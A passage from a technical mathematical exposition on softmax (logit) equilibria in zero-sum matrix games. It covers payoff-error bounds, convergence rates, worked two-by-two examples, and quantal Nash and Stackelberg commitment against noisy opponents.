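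Kuhn poker, a three-card game, is an apparent exception. The algorithm bluffs with probability 0.180, but the optimal strategy with the highest average entropy bluffs with probability 0.201. Leal (*The Curvature Shadow*, 2026) attributes the difference to a small shortfall in entropy, which shrinks as the regularisation weakens. Leal's entropy measure weights every decision point equally, whereas the proof above, applied to softmax over whole plans, concerns the weighted entropy that Ling and colleagues used. The two measures can favour different optimal strategies, so the poker result does not conflict with the proof.

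### Splitting the payoff error into three parts

The entropy bound limits the payoff error without showing where it comes from. For any optimal x* and y*, multiplying out the brackets confirms that

x'Ay − v* = (x − x*)'A(y − y*) + (x'Ay* − v*) + (x*'Ay − v*).

The expression x'Ay* − v* is the difference between her expected payoff against an optimal opponent and v*. It is never positive, and it is negative only when she sometimes plays rows that earn less than v* against y*. If row i falls short by s_i, her expected loss is the sum of x_i s_i over all rows. Playing such rows is a mistake in the ordinary sense, because they do badly against a competent opponent.

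The corresponding term for the column player is x*'Ay − v*. It is never negative, and it comes from his playing columns that give the row player more than v* against x*.

The joint deviation, (x − x*)'A(y − y*), is zero if either player plays optimally. It is positive when her departure from x* exploits his departure from y*, and negative when his exploits hers.

At an interior equilibrium, both players use every action, so every row has payoff v* against y* and every column has payoff v* against x*. Both mistake terms are therefore zero, and the payoff error equals the joint deviation, which can be positive or negative. In the running example at λ = 1, the row player plays row 1 and the column player plays column 1 more often than is optimal. The top-left entry is the largest, and the joint deviation is +0.016.

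### How fast each error shrinks

Below, λ stands for either precision, and both grow in a fixed ratio. The joint deviation is a product of two departures from optimal play, so it is of order 1/λ² if each departure is of order 1/λ.

We can show that the departures are this small with a theorem that Alan Hoffman proved in 1952. Under this theorem, the distance from a point to a set defined by linear inequalities is at most a constant times the point's largest violation of those inequalities. Her optimal strategies are the mixed strategies for which every entry of A'x is at least v*. The largest violation at x is her exploitability, which is at most of order 1/λ, so some optimal strategy lies within order 1/λ of x. The same holds for y. If we use these nearest optimal strategies as x* and y* in the identity, the joint deviation is of order 1/λ² in every game. At an interior equilibrium, the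 joint deviation is the only contribution to the payoff error, so the error is also of order 1/λ².

The regularised value converges more slowly because it includes the entropy terms themselves. Its error is approximately H(x*)/λ1 − H(y*)/λ2, where x* and y* are the highest-entropy optimal strategies. In the running example both entropies are 0.637, so the two terms cancel when the players are equally precise. If he is twice as precise as she is, the regularised value exceeds v* by about 0.318/λ1.

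Her exploitability is also of order 1/λ, but for a different reason. As he approaches his optimal strategy, he plays column 2 twice as often as column 1. A softmax player does this only if his expected loss is (log 2)/λ2 lower from column 2 than from column 1, so her equilibrium strategy must create that difference. An exact best responder would always play column 2, reducing her payoff to about 2/3 − (log 2)/(3λ2). To leading order, her exploitability therefore depends on his precision and not on hers.

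| Quantity | Bound for every matrix | Interior equilibrium at high precision |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium payoff minus v* | from −log m/λ1 to log n/λ2 | order 1/λ² |
| Regularised value minus v* | from −log n/λ2 to log m/λ1 | about H(x*)/λ1 − H(y*)/λ2 |
| v* minus her guarantee | at most log m/λ1 + log n/λ2 | about [H(y*) + log(largest y*_j)]/λ2 |

At λ = 20 in the running example, the payoff is 0.0004 below v*, while her guarantee is 0.012 below it, about thirty times as far. The leading term for the guarantee is zero only if y* is uniform.

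Let λ1 = 1/τ and λ2 = r/τ, and plot the regularised value F against τ. The payoff is the height at which the tangent to this curve meets the vertical axis, where τ = 0. The strategies x and y change with τ, but because they are a saddle point of F, these changes have no first-order effect on F. The slope of the curve is therefore H(x) − H(y)/r. Multiplying the slope by τ gives H(x)/λ1 − H(y)/λ2, which is the difference between F and the payoff. If F equals v* + aτ + bτ² near τ = 0, the tangent meets the axis at v* − bτ², so the payoff has no linear error and its quadratic error has the opposite sign to F's.

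### Strictly inferior actions

At an equilibrium that is not interior, the mistake terms can be non-zero, but they usually vanish much faster than the joint deviation. If a row earns s less than v* against the column player's limiting strategy, its softmax probability, relative to that of a row the row player keeps using, falls roughly as exp(−λ1 s).

If the running example has an extra row that always pays 0, that row is inferior by 2/3. The row player chooses it with probability 0.0007 at λ = 10 and less than one in a million at λ = 20. This lowers her payoff by about 0.0004 at λ = 10, compared with a joint deviation of about −0.0015, and by a negligible amount at λ = 20.

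The probability of an inferior action cannot decay faster than exponentially in λ. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (Tatarenko and Etesami, 2025) cites a lower bound of exp(−λδ)/m on the probability of each action, where m is the player's number of actions and δ is the range of the payoffs. When each player has one optimal action that is strictly better than the rest, players depart from optimal play only by choosing inferior actions, so the whole payoff error is exponentially small.

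### Ties and near-ties

The exponential rate requires each unused action to be strictly worse than the actions in use. The Goldman–Tucker theorem, which *AltGDA Achieves Global $O(1/T)$ Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) applies to matrix games, guarantees that every zero-sum game has at least one optimal pair with this property. If each player has only one optimal strategy, that pair is the limit of softmax play, and no unused action can tie with the actions in use.

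When there are several optimal strategies, the limit may be a different pair. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) places the tie-free solutions in the relative interior of the optimal set, away from its edges, but the highest-entropy strategy can lie on an edge, as in the following game.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −2 |

The value of the game is 0. The column player's only optimal strategy is always to play column 1, while the row player can play optimally by choosing row 1 with any probability of at least 2/3. Her highest-entropy optimal strategy uses a probability of exactly 2/3. Against that strategy, columns 1 and 2 both give an expected payoff of 0, even though the column player's optimal strategy never uses column 2.

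For her to play row 1 twice as often as row 2, its expected payoff must be (log 2)/λ higher, so he must play column 2 with probability about (log 2)/(3λ). This probability falls as 1/λ instead of exponentially. To make column 2 that rare, she must play row 1 often enough that his expected loss from playing column 2 is about (log λ)/λ. The payoff is the probability of column 2 times this loss, so it exceeds v* by an amount of order (log λ)/λ². At λ = 20, he plays column 2 about 1.7% of the time, and she earns 0.0034.

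For any fixed matrix, the payoff error is at most of order (log λ)/λ². This follows from applying the entropy bound to the nearest optimal strategies, which are at a distance of order 1/λ, because the entropies of two strategies a small distance d apart differ by at most order d log(1/d).

These rates apply once precision is high enough, and near-ties can make the required precision much higher. Weed illustrates the delay with one best option and many equally inferior ones. In the game version, he has a single column, and one of her 1,000 rows pays 1 while the rest pay 0. At λ = 5 she plays the good row only 13% of the time and falls 0.87 short of v*. At λ = 10 she falls 0.04 short. In general, she makes little progress until λ reaches about log m divided by the gap between the best row and the others, after which the exponential rate applies. Weed notes that a single almost-optimal alternative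 can make the relevant gap tiny, and gives a relaxed bound that ignores such alternatives but allows a small fixed error.

### How these rates compare with published guarantees

Most published guarantees bound exploitability by a term of order (log n)/λ. In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023) bound a player's gain from deviating by the temperature times the logarithm of the product of the players' numbers of actions. Tatarenko and Etesami use the logarithm of the largest number of actions instead. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2023) derive the same bound in a few lines and allow for play that has not quite reached the logit equilibrium. All three papers also cover games with more than two players.

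Cen and colleagues set the temperature to ε/(4(log m + log n)) so that the two exploitabilities add up to at most ε. With 100 actions a side and ε = 0.01, this means λ ≈ 3,700. That figure includes a margin for stopping their algorithm early; at the exact logit equilibrium, λ ≈ 920 is enough by the bound derived above. Estimating v* from the equilibrium payoff may require a much smaller λ than either figure, since the payoff error at an interior equilibrium shrinks as 1/λ².

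The published bounds hold for every matrix with payoffs on any scale, whereas the constants in the faster rates depend on the matrix. For any given λ, some matrix nearly attains the logarithmic bound. For example, if the row player has a million rows and all but one yield 11.5/λ less than the best row, she falls short of v* by about 10.5/λ, and the bound is log m/λ = 13.8/λ. No guarantee that depends only on the number of actions and the precision can therefore improve much on log m/λ, even for the payoff.

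With a continuum of actions, log m is infinite and there may be no gap between the best action and the next best. Under smoothness assumptions on the payoffs, *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (2020) still finds that a player can gain at most order 1/λ by deviating, up to logarithmic factors. Weed, citing work by Rigollet, notes that the slower 1/λ rate cannot be improved for an infinite-dimensional version of the single-player problem.

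## Worked examples: when softmax play raises, lowers or keeps the payoff

At an interior equilibrium, the payoff error comes entirely from the joint deviation. When each player has two actions, this error reduces to a short formula, and its sign depends only on the shape of the game and on which action each player uses more often.

### A formula for two-by-two games

Let the top row of the matrix be a, b and the bottom row c, d, and let D = a − b − c + d. The row player chooses row 1 with probability p and the column player chooses column 1 with probability q. Row 1 gives the row player (a − c)q + (b − d)(1 − q) more than row 2. This difference equals D(q − q*), where q* = (d − b)/D. Similarly, the column player loses D(p − p*) more with column 1 than with column 2, where p* = (d − c)/D.

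The term in pq has coefficient D in the expected payoff, and the payoff equals v* whenever p = p* or q = q*. Therefore

payoff − v* = D(p − p*)(q − q*).

Softmax players add one more relation each. Write logit(p) for the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For a softmax player with two actions, the log-odds equal the precision times the payoff difference:

logit(p) = λ1 D(q − q*),

logit(q) = −λ2 D(p − p*).

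Multiplying these two equations and dividing by −λ1λ2D gives

payoff − v* = −logit(p) logit(q)/(λ1λ2D).

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, solve the same pair of equations for the two temperatures from known play. In the running example, p = 0.522 has log-odds of 0.087, and at q = 0.362 row 1 earns 0.087 more than row 2, so her precision must be 1. Her precision can't be recovered when he plays exactly q*, because she then plays each row half the time whatever her precision is.

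### The sign rule

In any two-by-two game with an interior equilibrium, both cells on one diagonal pay the row player more than either cell on the other. If D is positive, the high-paying cells are the top left and bottom right. The formula is then positive when the two log-odds have opposite signs, so that the players' most frequent actions meet in the top right or bottom left. If D is negative, the high-paying cells are the top right and bottom left, and the formula is positive when the log-odds have the same sign. In both cases, the payoff is above v* exactly when the players' most frequent actions meet in a low-paying cell.

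In the running example at λ = 1, the payoff is above v* even though the most common outcome pays her nothing. She favours row 1 and he favours column 2, and play lands on that zero-paying cell a third of the time. But she favours row 1 only when he plays column 1 more often than is optimal, and he favours column 2 only when she plays row 1 more often than is optimal. Both players therefore overuse the actions that lead to the top-left cell, which pays her 2, and this raises the payoff above v*.

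The sign rule holds whenever players choose the better of two actions more than half the time and split evenly when the actions are equally good, even if their choices don't follow the exponential formula. *Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) derives the inequalities that these assumptions place on two-by-two play, and proves that another kind of noise yields exactly the same set of possible equilibria. In that model, players best-respond to noisy beliefs that overestimate the opponent's frequency as often as they underestimate it. The sign rule therefore also holds when the noise is in players' beliefs rather than in their choices.

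### The running example at equal precision

In the running example, D = 3 and p* = q* = 1/3. With the same λ for both players, the formula gives these payoffs:

| λ | p − p* | q − q* | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.7500 |
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.029 | 0.6831 |
| 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.6667 |
| 2 | 0.133 | −0.023 | 0.6577 |
| 3 | 0.094 | −0.033 | 0.6575 |
| 5 | 0.055 | −0.030 | 0.6616 |
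| 10 | 0.026 | −0.019 | 0.6652 |

A reader can check such tables with the function logit_solve_lambda, which returns the logit equilibrium at any chosen λ. Gambit's tutorial *Quantal response equilibria* demonstrates the function.

Under uniform play, the players get the prize of 2 a quarter of the time, compared with a ninth under optimal play, so the payoff starts well above v*. The payoff falls as the column player moves away from column 1, and it passes through v* at λ = 2 log 2, where he reaches his optimal frequency.

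At higher precision, she favours row 2, which happens only if he underuses column 1, and he favours column 2, which happens only if she overuses row 1. So the joint deviation is negative. The payoff reaches its minimum of about 0.6567 near λ = 2.4, then rises back towards v* from below, with an error close to −(log 2)²/(3λ²).

The payoff at λ = 2 log 2 is exactly v*, but her strategy is not optimal. She chooses each row half the time, and an opponent who knew this could hold her to 0.5 by always playing column 2. She gets v* only because he happens to be playing optimally. An observer who saw only the average payoff could not distinguish this pair from two exact maximisers.

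### Why the error changes sign

The same reversal happens in every two-by-two game with an interior equilibrium, provided that neither optimal strategy is uniform. Under uniform play the error is the average of the four entries minus v*, which equals D(1/2 − p*)(1/2 − q*). At high precision, p and q are close to p* and q*, so the error is approximately −logit(p*) logit(q*)/(λ1λ2D). The log-odds are negative for a probability below 1/2 and positive for one above, so logit(p*) logit(q*) has the same sign as (1/2 − p*)(1/2 − q*). Because of the minus sign, the two errors have opposite signs.

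When both players have the same precision λ, the payoff crosses v* only once. At a crossing, one player plays the optimal frequency, which makes the other split evenly. Either player could be the one at the optimal frequency, but only one of these two cases satisfies both softmax equations. If the top-left prize in the running example is X > 1 instead of 2, the crossing is at λ = 2 log X/(X − 1).

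A large prize makes the swing much bigger. With X = 9, the minimax value is 0.9, and each player should use the first action a tenth of the time. When both play uniformly, she gets 2.5 on average, and at λ = 0.1 she still gets 2.24. Her payoff falls to v* at λ ≈ 0.55, and at λ = 1 it is 0.768, about 15% below v*. By then he plays column 1 5.4% of the time, little more than half the optimal frequency, while she still plays row 1 39% of the time.

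Exchanging the players' roles in the original example and adding 2 to every entry gives a game in which noise first hurts the row player and then helps her:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 1 |

The game's value is 4/3. Uniform play yields 1.25, which is below the value, and softmax play with λ = 3 yields 1.3425, which is above it. Whether noise favours the maximising or the minimising player therefore depends on both the payoff matrix and the level of precision.

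### When one optimal strategy is uniform

The reversal disappears if uniform play is optimal for one of the players. In the next game, the column player's better reply to either row gives the row player 2 less than his other column would. She therefore has to play each row half the time to make him indifferent. He optimally plays column 1 a quarter of the time, and the value is 0.5.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
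|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

At λ = 1, she plays row 1 with probability 0.625 and he plays column 1 with probability 0.378. Both overuse the first action, and the payoff is 0.564. It stays above v* at every positive λ, in line with the entropy bound. The error is of order 1/λ³ rather than the usual 1/λ², because her log-odds approach zero at a rate of 1/λ and add another factor of 1/λ. By λ = 5 the payoff is 0.502.

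Her preference for row 1 is what Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) call an own-payoff effect in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*. Her optimal frequencies depend only on how much he can save by switching columns, so if both players optimized exactly, a larger prize for her would change his play and not hers. A softmax player instead moves towards the larger prize, and he can restrain her only by playing the column that contains it less often.

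The best-known examples of this effect come from games that are not zero-sum, where the experimenter can raise one player's prize without raising the other's loss. In an example from Gambit's tutorial, that player chooses the large-prize action with probability 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium. In the logit equilibria, the probability is 0.587 at λ = 1, 0.618 at λ = 2 and 0.617 at λ = 3.

Some of these games can be converted into zero-sum games. Yang and colleagues use the fact that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant is equivalent to changing that player's temperature, and that adding the same amount to both of the row player's payoffs in a column leaves her response unchanged. Rescaling and shifting payoffs in these ways turns a two-by-two game with a single, fully mixed Nash equilibrium into a zero-sum game with the same logit equilibrium, but the two players' precisions generally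 differ. In the zero-sum version of Gambit's example, the column player is 1.6 times as precise as the row player. The conversion preserves how often each action is played but not the payoffs, so the error formula applies only to the zero-sum version.

If both optimal strategies are nearly uniform, noise has little effect on play at any precision. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey designed a game in which each player has a Nash probability of 0.53. As the noise increases, the logit equilibria move along a small arc from that point to uniform play. In a zero-sum game with those optimal frequencies, the error under uniform play would be 0.03 × 0.03 × D, or 0.0009D, because each probability is 0.03 away from one half.

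### A game with a pure saddle point

The formula assumes an interior equilibrium. The following game has none, because row 1 is always better for her by 2 and column 1 is always better for him by 1. Exact maximisers play row 1 and column 1, and the value is 2.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

Here D = 0, so the joint deviation is zero and neither player's errors change the other's incentives. Each player faces an ordinary choice between two fixed alternatives, and the softmax probabilities have a closed form. She plays row 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(2λ)) and loses 2 each time. He plays column 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^λ) and gives her an extra 1 each time. The payoff is therefore

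2 − 2/(1 + e^(2λ)) + 1/(1 + e^λ).

| λ | Her probability of row 2 | His probability of column 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 2.083 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 2.042 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 2.007 |

Uniform players make both mistakes equally often, and hers loses twice as many points as his, so she starts half a point below the value. As λ grows, softmax players give up the larger mistake sooner, so her expected loss shrinks like e^(−2λ), while his shrinks only like e^(−λ). The payoff rises past v* at λ = log(1 + √2), about 0.88, peaks at 2.09 near λ = 1.66, and then falls back toward v*. At λ = 5 the error is 0.0066, almost entirely from his remaining mistakes. At λ = 10 it is below 0.00005, whereas in the running example it is still 0.0015.

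So when both players are equally precise and precision is high, the payoff moves against the player whose mistake loses less. This result depends more on the softmax formula than the sign rule does. Friedman observes that in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player also has an action that is always better, the general assumptions about noisy choice imply only that players use that action more than half the time. In the game above, those assumptions would allow any payoff between 1 and 2.5.

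If both players lose the same amount by making a mistake, the losses cancel at every λ. That happens when the top row is 2, 3 and the bottom row is 1, 2. Both players make mistakes less often as λ rises, but the average payoff is always 2.

### Symmetric games

Subtracting 2 from every entry of that last game leaves 0, 1 in the top row and −1, 0 in the bottom row. This is a symmetric zero-sum game, in which the players have the same actions and swapping places would not change either player's prospects. Its payoff matrix satisfies A = −A', meaning that the entry in row i and column j is minus the entry in row j and column i. The minimax value of such a game is 0, because he can guarantee himself any payoff that she can guarantee herself.

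Equally precise softmax players also average exactly 0, for any number of actions and at every λ. Since −A' = A, his softmax equation is hers with x and y exchanged, so if (x, y) is a logit equilibrium, (y, x) is one too. A zero-sum game has only one logit equilibrium (Ma gives a proof), so x = y and the payoff is x'Ax. A number equals its own transpose, so x'Ax = x'A'x = −x'Ax, and the payoff must be 0. The argument fails when the precisions differ, because exchanging x and y no longer turns one equation into the other.

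Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes shows how much play can move while the payoff stays put. Suppose that rock wins 2 from scissors and that the other two winning moves win 1:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The optimal strategy plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper is the best defence against players who try to win the double prize. When both players have the same precision, they use the following frequencies.

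| λ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff | Loss to an exact best responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.389 | 0.239 | 0 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.289 | 0.487 | 0.224 | 0 | 0.065 |
| ∞ | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |

Against a uniform opponent, rock earns 1/3, paper 0 and scissors −1/3. At low precision, players therefore play rock more often and scissors less often than they would at random, even though they ought to play rock less. As rock becomes more common, paper earns more, and at higher precision it becomes the most common choice. At every precision, each player's errors benefit the opponent exactly as much as the opponent's errors benefit that player. Neither player loses on average, but the last column shows that both can still be exploited.

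When all the stakes are equal, softmax play does not move away from the minimax strategies either. *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (2013) models players who repeatedly make logit responses to past play, and the frequency of each action settles at one third. Play in matching pennies also stays uniform, and the payoff is 0 whatever the two players' precisions, as long as the matrix does not list an action twice.

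Such a result can hold for noisy choice in general. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) proves it for a game with three actions per player, assuming only that players use better actions more often. If the row player used one action more than a third of the time, the column player's reply would make that action worse than the alternatives, so she would have to use it less than a third of the time, which is a contradiction. Assuming that she used it less than a third of the time also leads to a contradiction, so uniform play is the only equilibrium.

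## When one player is more precise than the other

A more precise player makes fewer mistakes against any fixed strategy. But at equilibrium her opponent responds to her actual frequencies, so he plays differently once she becomes more precise. The table shows the outcome in the running example, with payoffs of 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, when one player's λ stays at 1 and the other's varies.

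| The λ that varies | Row player's payoff as λ1 varies | Row player's payoff as λ2 varies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.689 | 0.811 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.652 |
| 5 | 0.675 | 0.639 |
| 20 | 0.669 | 0.650 |
| ∞ | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The row player's payoff falls steadily as her own precision rises, and she would do better to choose by coin toss than to maximise exactly. The column player, who wants the payoff to be low, gains from precision up to about λ2 = 5. As his precision increases further, the payoff rises back to the minimax value of 2/3.

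The formula for two-by-two games with an interior equilibrium explains both patterns. The payoff minus v* is D(p − p*)(q − q*), where q is his softmax response to her frequency p. This difference is zero at p = p* and at p̂, the frequency at which he plays q*. It is positive between p* and p̂ and negative outside that interval. As λ1 rises from zero, p moves from 1/2 towards p̂. In the running example, p̂ = (1 + log 2/λ2)/3, which is 0.564 when λ2 = 1. Since 1/2 lies between p* = 1/3 and 0.564, she earns more than v* at every finite λ1. When λ2 = 5, p̂ is 0.380 and 1/2 lies outside the interval, so noise lowers her payoff. She gets 0.538 at λ1 = 0, 0.662 at λ1 = 5 and 0.667 in the limit as λ1 → ∞.

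### Exact maximisation: quantal Nash equilibrium

In the bottom row of the table, one player's precision is infinite. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) calls this case a quantal Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which one player best-responds exactly and the other responds by softmax.

Suppose the row player is the exact maximiser and λ2 = 1. If she always played row 1, the column player would play column 1 only 12% of the time, and row 2 would be better for her. If she always played row 2, he would play column 1 73% of the time, and row 1 would be better. She must therefore mix, which an exact maximiser does only when both rows earn the same. They earn the same only when he plays his optimal strategy, so she earns 2/3. She plays row 1 with probability 0.564, the frequency at which his softmax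 response is that optimal strategy.

An exact maximiser never gets less than v* at such an equilibrium, because whatever strategy her opponent plays, some row earns her at least v*. In larger games she can get more if her opponent sometimes plays columns that none of his optimal strategies use.

### Commitment: quantal Stackelberg equilibrium

She can do better by committing to a frequency in advance. A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the strategy x that maximises x'Ay when y is his softmax response to x. The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before moving.

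In the running example with λ2 = 1, her best commitment is to play row 1 with probability 0.447. He then plays column 1 with probability 0.416, and she earns 0.695, compared with 0.683 at the logit equilibrium with λ1 = 1 and 0.667 at the quantal Nash equilibrium. The commitment has to bind her because, against his response, row 1 earns 0.83 and row 2 earns 0.58. If she maximised exactly, she would want to switch to row 1, and if he expected that, he would avoid column 1.

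When both players are exact, commitment brings no such advantage in a zero-sum game. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes the computation of an optimal commitment as a generalisation of computing a maximin strategy, and in zero-sum games the two coincide. The saddle function shows why softmax separates them. With an exact row player it becomes x'Ay − H(y)/λ2, and once he has responded to x, it equals

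−(1/λ2) log Σ_j exp(−λ2 (A'x)_j),

a smoothed version of the smallest entry of A'x. Her quantal Nash strategy maximises this expression, which is the payoff minus his entropy divided by λ2. Her quantal Stackelberg strategy maximises the payoff alone. The quantal Nash player thus chooses as if his randomness were a cost to her, although his randomness is what she could profit from. As λ2 goes to infinity the entropy term vanishes, and both problems become the ordinary maximin problem.

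Some noisy opponents do not cause this split. Suppose the follower plays his best action with probability 0.5, his second-best with probability 0.3, and divides the rest equally among his other actions, however large the payoff differences are. Milec and colleagues prove that an algorithm that normally finds quantal Nash strategies then finds the best commitment. This follower in effect minimises the leader's payoff exactly, but can choose only how to assign a fixed set of probabilities to his actions, so minimax reasoning still applies. Softmax play lacks this property because its probabilities depend on the sizes of the payoff differences.

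Her best commitment against his softmax response earns at least v*, because committing to x* guarantees that much. The upper entropy bound on the payoff holds for any strategy of hers, so the best commitment earns at most (log n − H(y*))/λ2 more than v*. If uniform play is optimal for him, this margin is zero and she earns exactly v*. For any fixed x, raising λ2 lowers his expected loss at a rate equal to the variance of the column payoffs under his softmax response, so the value of the best commitment never rises with his precision. In the running example, that value is 2/3 + 0.028/λ2 unless λ2 is very small. Its advantage over v* shrinks as 1/λ2, more slowly than the 1/λ² error of the logit equilibrium.

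### Games in which minimax play or a dominated action is better

An exact maximiser can earn less against a softmax opponent than a player who ignores the opponent's errors and plays the minimax strategy. Adding a third column to matching pennies gives a small example.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The value is 0, and her only optimal strategy plays each row half the time. If λ2 = 1, he responds by playing column 3 by mistake 10% of the time, and she earns 0.151. Row 1 earns 0.30 and row 2 earns 0, so an exact maximiser shifts towards row 1. He reacts by playing column 2 more and making the column 3 mistake less often. At the quantal Nash equilibrium she plays row 1 with probability 0.568 and earns only 0.124, and an exact opponent could hold her to −0.136.

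Milec and colleagues prove that for every finite precision λ, there are games in which the minimax strategy earns more than the quantal Nash strategy. In their example with λ = 1, the minimax strategy plays one action with probability 1/6 and earns 1.6438, while the quantal Nash strategy plays it with probability 0.1744 and earns 1.6366. Dividing all payoffs by λ gives an example for any other precision.

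They also give two games for a follower with λ = 0.92. In their Game 1, the row player chooses between X and Y:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −4 | −5 | 8 | −4 |
| Y | −5 | −4 | −4 | 8 |

The game's value is −4.5. Equal mixing is both the minimax and the quantal Nash strategy, and it earns the leader −4.484 against the softmax follower. Her payoff from commitment has three local peaks as the probability of X varies, and equal mixing is the lowest. The two best commitments put about 11% on one row and 89% on the other, and each earns −4.476. When she plays X 11% of the time, the follower plays column C, a bad choice for him, about 8% of the time, compared with 0.1% under equal mixing. This commitment earns 0.008 more than equal mixing but carries a large risk, since an opponent who best-responds exactly could hold her to −4.89.

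In Game 2, row X is better than row Y whatever the follower does:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| X | −2 | 8 |
| Y | −2.2 | −2.5 |

A leader who uses the minimax or quantal Nash strategy always plays X. Column B then gives the follower 10 less than column A, so he almost never chooses it, and she earns −1.999. Under the best commitment, she plays the dominated row Y about 83% of the time. Column B then gives him only 1.5 less than column A, so he chooses it 20% of the time, and she earns −1.864. The sacrifice she makes by playing Y is smaller than her gain from his more frequent errors.

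### How hard the two strategies are to compute

Milec and colleagues prove that finding a quantal Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. They choose λ so large that the softmax player plays almost a best response, then use the known hardness of finding an approximate Nash equilibrium, which comes from games that are not zero-sum. In a zero-sum matrix game with a logit opponent, the function x'Ay − H(y)/λ2 is linear in x and strictly convex in y, so a quantal Nash equilibrium is a saddle point that standard convex optimisation can find.

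The best commitment is harder to find, because the payoff as a function of x can have several peaks, as in Game 1. Milec and colleagues prove NP-hardness for zero-sum games with a logit follower, but only for those with several moves and hidden information, not for zero-sum matrices. Their proof encodes the partition problem, the task of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The leader assigns each number to a group, then the follower picks a group and the leader receives its sum. If the sums differ, the follower picks the smaller more often, so the leader does best when they are equal. To stop her from equalizing the sums by splitting every number in half, the proof ties each assignment to a small game like Game 1, where equal mixing is not a best commitment.

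The order of difficulty is different with exact players. *Open problem* (2026) notes that one can compute an optimal commitment in any two-player matrix game in polynomial time, while computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. For games with several moves, *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games* (Černý, Lisý and colleagues, 2021) approximates the best commitment against a softmax follower with a guaranteed error bound. Its method was several orders of magnitude faster than general nonlinear optimisation and found better strategies.

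### Gain against exploitability

Milec and colleagues score a strategy by its exploitability and by its gain, which is its payoff against the softmax opponent minus v*. In the running example with λ2 = 1, the two measures compare as follows.

| Row player's strategy | Probability of row 1 | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway to the best commitment | 0.390 | 0.021 | 0.057 |
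| Quantal Stackelberg | 0.447 | 0.028 | 0.113 |
| Quantal Nash | 0.564 | 0 | 0.231 |

The quantal Nash strategy does no better than minimax play against the softmax opponent and is by far the easiest to exploit. Moving only halfway from minimax play to the best commitment keeps three-quarters of the gain with half the risk.

One compromise, the restricted Nash response, comes from earlier work on poker. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it as a player's optimal strategy against an opponent who follows a fixed model with probability w and otherwise best-responds to her. Milec and colleagues replace the fixed model with a softmax response and call the result a restricted quantal response. In the running example, w = 0.8 makes her play row 1 with probability 0.446, almost exactly as in the best commitment. She plays the minimax strategy when w is below 2/3 and the quantal Nash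 strategy when w = 1.

Their experiments used 1,000 random zero-sum matrix games with 100 actions a side, as well as random games with several moves. Against softmax opponents, gradient ascent on the payoff gained most but did not scale to large games. The restricted response gained more than either quantal Nash play or the best minimax strategy they could find, and was less exploitable than the other strategies that modelled the opponent. On a version of the bidding card game Goofspiel with almost 100 million possible histories, the results were:

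| Strategy | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate minimax | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| Quantal Nash | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Restricted quantal response | 2.412 | 3.849 |

Modelling the opponent doubled the gain here but raised exploitability more than thirtyfold. The restricted response improved on quantal Nash play by only 2% in gain and 5% in exploitability. The averages for random games with several moves also leave out games in which minimax was already the best strategy found. This was true of about 92% of the smallest games, so the researchers had to generate 3,571 to collect 300. For the largest games, they had to generate only 317.

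They also found that a player can improve on quantal Nash play by assuming that her opponent is more precise than he is. Assuming about twice his true λ worked best. A possible reason is that in two-by-two games the gain is zero at both the minimax frequency p* and the quantal Nash frequency p̂, and peaks roughly midway between them. Doubling the assumed λ2 halves her distance from p*, which puts her at the midpoint. In the running example, this yields a frequency of 0.449 and a payoff within 0.0001 of the best commitment's. In the experiments, the restricted response still did better on average.

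### Misjudging the opponent's precision

A player who commits to a strategy needs an estimate of her opponent's λ2. The next table gives her payoff in the running example when she chooses the best commitment for one value of λ2 but his actual λ2 is different.

| λ2 she assumes | True λ2 = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
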